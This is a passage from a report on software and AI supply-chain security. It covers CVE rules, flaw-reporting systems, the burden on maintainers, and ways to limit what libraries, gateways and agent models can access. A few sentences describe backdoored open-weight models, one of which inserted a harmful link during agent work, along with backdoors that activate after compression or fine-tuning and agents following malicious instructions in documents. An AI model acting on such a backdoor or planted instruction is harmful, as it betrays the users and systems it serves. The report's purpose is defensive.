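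The CVE rules that took effect on 25 August 2026 cover such cases in more detail. CNAs should treat a default setting as a vulnerability if it lets attackers exploit the product directly, which describes Ray well. But they may decide otherwise if the setting is consistently well documented and widely known, and Anyscale could argue that Ray's was. The rules don't apply retroactively, so they don't settle the old dispute.

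The rules for assigning CVEs also include a test that bears on the argument between OX Security and Anthropic about MCP. If developers can follow a specification securely, each program that follows it insecurely needs its own CVE. If there is no secure way to follow it, the flaw gets a single CVE. Anthropic's position implies a separate CVE for each affected product, and the fixes to some of those products tend to support that.

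### A standard report and shared routing

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) grew out of a 2024 workshop and proposed a disclosure system for AI. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the participants called for standard flaw reports, AI disclosure programmes, and better ways to share findings. They used "flaw" to mean unsafe behaviour as well as security holes.

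Some of the same researchers then surveyed 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, public agencies and others (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *FLARE-AI*). They found that the forms had between seven and 53 fields and only three allowed anonymous reports. Most asked for the model's name but not for its version or how the reporter had accessed it, both of which a developer needs to reproduce the problem. The researchers found little evidence that AI companies pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same flaw. Someone warning a dozen organisations could spend a day or more filling in forms, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*.

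FLARE-AI is a free web form for reporting AI flaws, with six required fields and up to 30 in all. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form directs people with such material to the proper authorities, since even submitting it as evidence may be illegal. For everything else, it produces a machine-readable report and suggests who should receive it, but the reporter decides. Reporters can also download the file and send it themselves.

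The system launched as a demonstration on 1 July 2026, with only a few organisations receiving reports through it. Its developers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. They have also left for later work the flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data, which are among the hardest for downstream users of open models. A report about an open model would be more useful if it also gave the file's hash and the name of whoever compressed it.

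CERT/CC has agreed to take part. Carnegie Mellon University says CERT/CC staff will review reports from FLARE-AI and, where appropriate, contact every affected developer and issue CVEs. This could help with a flaw in a popular base model, because whoever finds it is unlikely to know who has built on the model.

The same group has argued that people who test AI systems in good faith need legal protection. HackerOne, a company that runs vulnerability-reporting programmes, now offers standard terms for such protection. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* reports that organisations adopting them promise not to take legal action, relax some of their terms of service, and support researchers if somebody else makes a claim. The promise covers only systems that the organisation owns or controls. A researcher who tests a downloaded model on their own machine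 needs it less, but one who tests another company's chatbot built on that model would need that company's permission, even if the model's developer has adopted the terms.

### More reports than maintainers can handle

All of this assumes that somebody has time to read the report. In April 2026, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models. Stanley, who works on open-source projects, was tempted to stop keeping such flaws secret, because anyone else with a similar model could presumably find them. *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Lang, 2026) quotes another participant who agreed, arguing that people should consider these flaws already public. Coopersmith (2026) later replied that others facing similar floods of reports, including Linux kernel maintainers, seemed to agree.

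The argument for publishing before a fix makes sense for flaws that are easy to find, but not for every flaw. Some, like the weakness in HAWK, take even a very strong model days to find. Publishing such a flaw before it is fixed would give attackers something they might not have found for months. A reasonable compromise would be a shorter embargo for flaws that a common model finds quickly.

Published vulnerabilities are increasing too. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) gives these figures from the researcher Jerry Gamblin:

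| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New CVEs a day | 132 | 174 (early in the year) |
| New CVEs in the whole year | 48,171 | 70,135 (forecast) |

Gamblin warns against treating the growth as a catastrophe. Some of the increase comes from better record-keeping, because more organisations now issue CVEs. Only a small share of the flaws need urgent action.

The maintainers' workload is a more serious problem. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), participants complained of duplicate reports, false alarms and flaws that a model had invented. AI-written reports can be so long that a maintainer struggles to find the real problem. Tools also find flaws in abandoned projects, where nobody may be responsible for the code. Speakers asked for short reports with a working demonstration, a test and, if possible, a proposed fix.

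The maintainers of curl ended their bug bounty, which paid for valid reports, at the end of January 2026 because poor AI-written reports were taking up too much of their time. Without the money, people have less reason to submit guesses, but skilled researchers also have less reason to look for flaws. One speaker at the forum suggested rewarding fixes as well as discoveries, which would pay for the work now in shortest supply.

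The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is meant to shift more of that work to the companies whose models find the flaws. For six months, participating AI companies can issue CVEs for flaws they discover in other people's software, unless the supplier already has its own arrangements. A human must check each finding, and the company must notify the supplier before publishing and include a proposed fix where feasible. The programme will then decide whether to continue the pilot.

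Under one of the pilot's rules, companies should not issue a CVE if attackers can reach the flaw only in an installation that the supplier doesn't support. This would spare maintainers many pointless reports, but it could leave out cases like ShadowRay. Ray's supplier doesn't support internet-facing servers, and attackers exploited thousands of them.

Maintainers already have a long backlog of flaws to fix. In early November, 4,458 of the findings Anthropic had reported had no known patch. Roughly 28,000 more possible flaws had been neither checked by the outside firms nor reported to a maintainer. If only half of those are real, maintainers can expect about 14,000 further reports from Anthropic alone.

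AI can write some of the fixes. A speaker from the bank Capital One told the forum that about 80% of the bank's AI-generated fixes needed no changes, although people still reviewed them. A volunteer who cannot tell which fixes need changes has to read them all.

New funding for this work includes $12.5 million in grants from the Linux Foundation and $35 million in credits from Anthropic for organisations that help maintainers. The credits pay for running a model, not for a maintainer's time. If all of the Linux Foundation's grants went towards the 4,458 unpatched findings, they would provide about $2,800 for each, which might cover a few days of a skilled engineer's work, but the grants are for open-source security in general. Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation told the forum that companies relying on open-source projects should also contribute expertise, patches and tools.

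## How can a downstream user decide what to rely on?

Few companies can pay for a full audit of everything they install, and most audits soon go out of date. But a company can usually work out how much damage a component could do, which is easier than deciding whether to trust it. It can then ask for stronger evidence for components that could do more damage.

### A procedure

1. Suppose that the component is hostile. List what it could read, change, send out or spend, including through any passwords and keys it can find.
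2. Collect the available evidence on whether the file is authentic, the code is sound, the author is honest and any model behaves as claimed.
3. Compare the evidence with the access.
4. If the evidence is too weak, take away access, for example by removing keys, blocking the network or using a separate machine.
5. If the job needs more access than the evidence can justify, pay for a review or decline the component.

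Supposing that the component is hostile also covers honest mistakes, because an attacker who exploits a flaw often gains whatever access the component has. These are reasonable minimums for the comparison:

| What a hostile component could reach | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Only its own sandbox | The right file from the right project |
| Private data, with no way to send it out | Also, recent maintenance and a working security contact |
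| Credentials, or private data and the network | Also, enforced review of changes, a release whose origin the user can verify, and a published audit of the most sensitive code |
| Systems the company cannot afford to lose | More than open projects normally publish, so reduce the access or commission a review |

When time is limited, restricting what a component can access is often more useful than gathering evidence that it is safe. A component cannot steal a key it has no access to, whereas evidence reduces the chance that the component is unsafe by an amount that is hard to judge, because nobody can estimate that chance well.

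### Which signals are worth checking

A good signal is hard to fake and helps answer a particular question. A published audit gives evidence about flaws in one version. Enforced review makes it hard for one dishonest or careless person to change the code alone, and outsiders can often see in the repository whether a second person approved recent changes. But someone with the owner's access can switch such protections off, as the attacker who took over LiteLLM's release system in October did.

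A security contact is useful if somebody answers it. The company can look at past advisories to see how long the project took to fix reported flaws. Those advisories are much better evidence of a working contact than an address in a policy file.

Stars, downloads and a familiar name are weak evidence, since attackers can inflate the counts, imitate names and compromise well-known projects. But popularity does help, because people tend to catch malicious releases of popular packages within hours, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. A malicious release of an obscure package might go unnoticed for longer.

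### Does OpenSSF Scorecard predict vulnerabilities?

Scorecard is a free tool that inspects a GitHub repository and gives it an overall score out of 10. It has 18 checks, such as whether the project reviews changes, runs fuzz tests or has a security policy. Checks that the tool can't evaluate don't lower the score.

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether the score predicts vulnerabilities. Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022) found in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* that JavaScript and Python packages with higher scores had more reported vulnerabilities, though their models explained only 9% to 12% of the variation. *DCI* (2026) attributes the result to popularity, since projects with better security practices tend to attract more scrutiny.

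Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, studied 146,951 JavaScript repositories and found that those with higher scores tended to have fewer vulnerabilities. Unlike the earlier study, which counted every flaw ever reported in a package, this one counted only flaws that were still open, including those in dependencies, and adjusted for age, size and popularity.

Both results can be true if well-run projects find more flaws and leave fewer of them unfixed. The later result may also partly reflect how Scorecard calculates its score, since one of its checks looks for unfixed vulnerabilities. When Zahan and Williams examined practices separately, code review was associated with more known vulnerabilities, probably because reviewers find them.

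A smaller study, *AgOSS* (2026), covered 66 repositories of mostly agricultural software. It found no significant correlation between the score and the number of known vulnerabilities, the number per package, or the number that attackers had exploited. A sample of 66 could easily miss a modest relationship.

None of these studies measured undiscovered flaws or the chance of a malicious release, so a high score is not evidence that a component is safe. A low score is also easy to misread, because the median was only 3.9 for Apache Software Foundation projects and 2.9 for research software, according to *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026).

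The individual checks are more useful than the total score, but a company can't require good results from every component. Only 24% of the repositories that Zahan and Williams studied earned any points for code review, and only 14% earned any for protecting their main branch against unapproved changes. It makes sense to require good results only from components with access to something valuable.

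### A plotting library in a sandbox

Suppose an analyst wants to chart sales figures with a little-known library. The analyst's company runs the library in a sandbox that contains a copy of the figures but has no network connection or keys. A hostile library could still draw a misleading chart, waste computing time or try to break out of the sandbox.

The analyst should check that the package name is exactly right, follow the link from the project's own website, and record the file's hash. The analyst should also install the package inside the sandbox, since some packages run code during installation. Charts should be exported from the sandbox as plain images, because an interactive chart may contain code that runs outside the sandbox, in the browser of whoever opens it.

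Whether a library runs in a sandbox matters more than how modest its purpose is. A malicious plotting library installed alongside the gateway could run whenever any Python program started, as the October malware in LiteLLM did, and read the gateway's keys.

The company should decline the library if it needs network access or has to run under the analyst's normal account. Paying for a review would rarely make sense, because the analyst could use a better-known library instead.

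### A model gateway that holds cloud credentials

A hostile AI gateway could read every prompt and use every key it holds. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) lists AI gateways among the products whose flaws attackers exploited in the first half of 2026.

The company should therefore check the release's signature and build record, and require that the release was built from the correct source repository. It should also look for enforced code review, a published audit and a good record of fixing flaws. Past incidents can also provide evidence. After the March attack, LiteLLM had outside researchers at Veria Labs check its last 20 versions for signs of compromise. Their check is a good reason to trust those versions, but not later ones.

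Next, the company should run the gateway on a dedicated machine and give it keys that can only call models, each with a spending limit. The company should also block the machine's outgoing connections except those to the model providers. An attacker who took over the gateway could still read prompts and spend up to the limit, and might send data out through an account with one of those providers, but could not use the gateway's keys to delete the company's databases.

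Keys with narrower permissions also affect whether a review is worth paying for. Suppose a review costs $40,000 and a compromise would cost $1 million. The review pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a compromise by at least four percentage points while the review is up to date. If narrower keys reduce the possible loss to $100,000, the review would have to lower the chance by 40 points, which is implausible.

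A company should decline a gateway that requires administrator access to its cloud account. If the company uses only one or two providers, it may not need a gateway.

### An open-weight model that drives an agent with shell access

A shell lets a user type commands to the operating system. An agent with shell access can read files, install programs and delete data, within the limits of the account it runs under.

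The company should download the weights from the original developer in a format that cannot run code, check their hash or signature, and compare the chat template with the developer's. It should also test the exact file it will use, with the same settings and tools.

Even good test results would not justify giving the agent unrestricted access to an important machine, because scanners can miss hidden behaviour in the weights. A model with no hidden behaviour might also follow a malicious instruction in a document it reads.

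The agent should work on a disposable machine with a copy of the project, no long-lived keys, and access only to the websites it needs. A person should review its changes before they leave that machine, because the sandbox does not make the agent's code safe to run elsewhere. When researchers tested a poisoned model with OpenHands, it added a harmful link to otherwise normal work.

If the company needs an outside review, it should probably have the sandbox and the agent program reviewed, because reviewers can examine these much more thoroughly than the weights. The company should not let the agent run commands unsupervised on a machine that holds customer data or can delete backups.

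### How long to wait before updating

A company also has to decide how soon to install new versions. Waiting a few days gives other people time to catch a malicious release. In *Package managers need to cool down*, Nesbitt (2026) cites the engineer William Woodruff's review of ten supply-chain attacks. In eight of them, the malicious release was available for less than a week. But insanitybit (2025) objects in *On dependency cooldowns* that waiting also delays fixes.

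To compare the two risks, let *m* be the chance that a release is malicious and that the company would install it before its withdrawal, assuming the withdrawal comes within seven days. Let *f* be the chance that the release fixes a flaw in the version the company now runs, and *x* the chance that somebody exploits that flaw against the company during a seven-day wait. If either kind of attack would cost *L*, then

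Expected loss from installing at once = *m* × *L*

Expected loss from waiting seven days = *f* × *x* × *L*

Malicious releases that survive longer than a week don't affect the comparison, because the company would install them either way.

The value of *m* depends on how the company updates. An automatic updater that checks once a day has about a 1 in 24 chance of fetching a malicious release that is available for one hour. A build system that fetches the newest version dozens of times a day is much more likely to get it.

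The figures below are hypothetical. They assume that *L* is $500,000 and *m* is 1 in 10,000, so installing a release immediately has an expected loss of $50.

| Release | *f* | *x* | Loss from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine update that might also fix a flaw | 5% | 1 in 5,000 | $5 | Wait |
| Announced fix for a program that reads only the company's own files | 100% | 1 in 50,000 | $10 | Wait |
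| Announced fix for a service that outsiders can reach | 100% | 1 in 500 | $1,000 | Install at once |
| Announced fix for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting | 100% | 1 in 50 | $10,000 | Install at once |

Waiting is better when *f* × *x* is smaller than *m*. With these figures, the company should install an announced fix at once if the chance of an attack during the week is above 1 in 10,000.

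A general exception for security fixes is sensible, even though some of them fail that test. In the table, installing a fix too early adds $40 to the expected loss, while delaying one for an exposed service adds $950. A small team can avoid a lot of work by accepting the smaller loss. The exception should apply only to fixes with an advisory in a vulnerability database, because an attacker could describe a malicious release as an urgent fix.

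By Garrity's figures, about 200 of the CVEs published in the first half of 2026, or about 0.6%, had known exploitation within 31 days. The chance that attackers would use a typical flaw against a particular company in a given week is presumably much lower. But of the flaws newly recorded as exploited, attackers had already used 23% by the day the CVE appeared, so anyone who waits to fix one of those is already exposed.

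A directive from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recommends patching within as little as three days in cases such as active exploitation or public exposure. A seven-day wait without exceptions would miss that deadline.

A shorter delay may be enough. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, now waits three days by default before proposing an ordinary update, but exempts security updates. If the risk of exploitation is the same every day, waiting three days adds less than half as much risk as waiting seven, and still avoids releases that the registry withdraws within hours.

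Seven days is nevertheless the most common choice among early adopters. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* that 64.3% of the general delays in popular projects were seven days. Many of these projects may not have calculated the delay themselves. Warnings from a security checker prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, and one such checker, zizmor, warns by default about any delay shorter than seven days.

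Delaying the installation of new releases does little against a backdoor that lies dormant for months. Datadog Security Labs' *Dependency cooldowns* adds that a delay doesn't protect against honest mistakes in versions already published. Developers can also easily bypass the delay by accident. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, points out that a developer who installed LiteLLM by hand, outside a project with a delay, could have received the malicious version.

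### What official guidance asks for

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) led the most detailed joint government guidance on AI supply chains. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) lists an expanded version from March 2026. Agencies in seven other countries support the guidance, including the US National Security Agency but not CISA.

NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* advises organisations to "treat all content sourced from the web as untrusted". It also advises them to quarantine and test outside data, keep a register of approved model versions, and give software only the permissions it needs. Its other recommendations include bills of materials, reproducible builds, and contracts that give customers the right to audit suppliers.

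CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with ASD and other agencies, covers open-source and AI software. Under this guidance, an SBOM should list every component, including indirect dependencies, with hashes, and carry the signature of whoever made it. It must also mark any information that is unknown or withheld.

That document adds no special entries for AI, and a list may leave out non-code files, possibly including weights. CISA and its G7 partners cover AI separately in guidance from May 2026. TechInformed's *CISA, G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements* reports that the guidance calls for details of models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance.

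NIST's Secure Software Development Framework mainly sets out high-level practices for software producers. A 2024 supplement on generative AI adds that organisations should verify a model's integrity, provenance and security before using it. ASD's guidance links its list of risks to NIST's classification of attacks on machine learning.

Much of this advice assumes a supplier who can answer questions, and open projects often publish less than it asks for:

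| Evidence in the guidance | What a user of open components usually finds |
|---|---|
| A complete, signed list of software components | At best a list of direct dependencies, which the user can extend with free tools |
| Training data sources and known limitations | A partial description, rarely the data itself |
| Instructions for rebuilding a model and checking the result | Too little detail, even for popular compressed copies |
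| Audit rights and agreed security duties | A licence that disclaims warranty |

A company can fill some of these gaps itself. CISA's rules allow someone other than the producer to write a bill of materials, so the company could write one and mark the training data as unknown.

ASD's advice on reproducible builds is harder to apply. ASD suggests that users could build a model from its parts and check the result with a hash. This can work for compressing a model, but not for ordinary training.

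ASD also suggests compressing or fine-tuning a model to disrupt hidden malware or malicious changes. This may help against some attacks, but researchers have built backdoors that become active only after compression or fine-tuning. A company that follows this advice should test the altered model again.

### What if a small user cannot do this?

A two-person firm can separate keys from experiments, record hashes and turn on an update delay in an afternoon. But it cannot investigate hundreds of packages, so it needs other people to judge most of the code.

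A downstream user can choose to install software from a curated repository. On npm and PyPI, a new release is available worldwide within seconds. Nesbitt contrasts this with Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora, where a maintainer handles each update before most users receive it. Debian normally keeps a new version in its "unstable" collection for two to ten days before moving it to "testing". However, curated repositories may lack the newest AI software, and the xz backdoor still reached early versions of some distributions.

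Paterson wants npm and PyPI to hold back new releases in a similar way. He argues that people who set their own delays rely on others to install malicious releases first and get hacked. This is partly right, although scanners and researchers can also find malware without getting hacked. A central queue would give them time to check new releases and would protect users who have never heard of update delays. It would need a quick route for urgent fixes, like the exceptions Debian's security team already grants.

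Users can also share the cost of audits. If 200 firms split a $40,000 review, each pays $200, though every firm has a reason to let the others pay. Mozilla's cargo-vet tool lets organisations that use the Rust programming language publish their reviews of specific package versions for others to rely on. A similar arrangement could work well for model files, since test results for one file apply to anyone who runs a file with the same hash and settings.

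*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) goes further, proposing that people review and certify software modules and that developers and AI agents build only from those. The closest existing example it cites is Microsoft's collection of approved modules for setting up cloud systems. The proposal is a design, not a working service, and Enyedi acknowledges that certifying enough modules remains an open problem.

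A firm with some money can buy a supported distribution or a filtering service. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that delaying the adoption of new releases cannot distinguish an urgent fix from a malicious release, and recommends a filter that quarantines suspicious releases. Sonatype sells such filters, so buyers should ask for measurements of what the filters miss and how often they block harmless releases.

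Before paying for a supported distribution, the firm should ask which versions the seller reviewed, how quickly it must supply fixes, and whether the contract covers model weights. A contract that covers only installation help is no evidence of security. The firm still has to work out what each component could access, because an outside seller won't know which keys and files are on the firm's machines.
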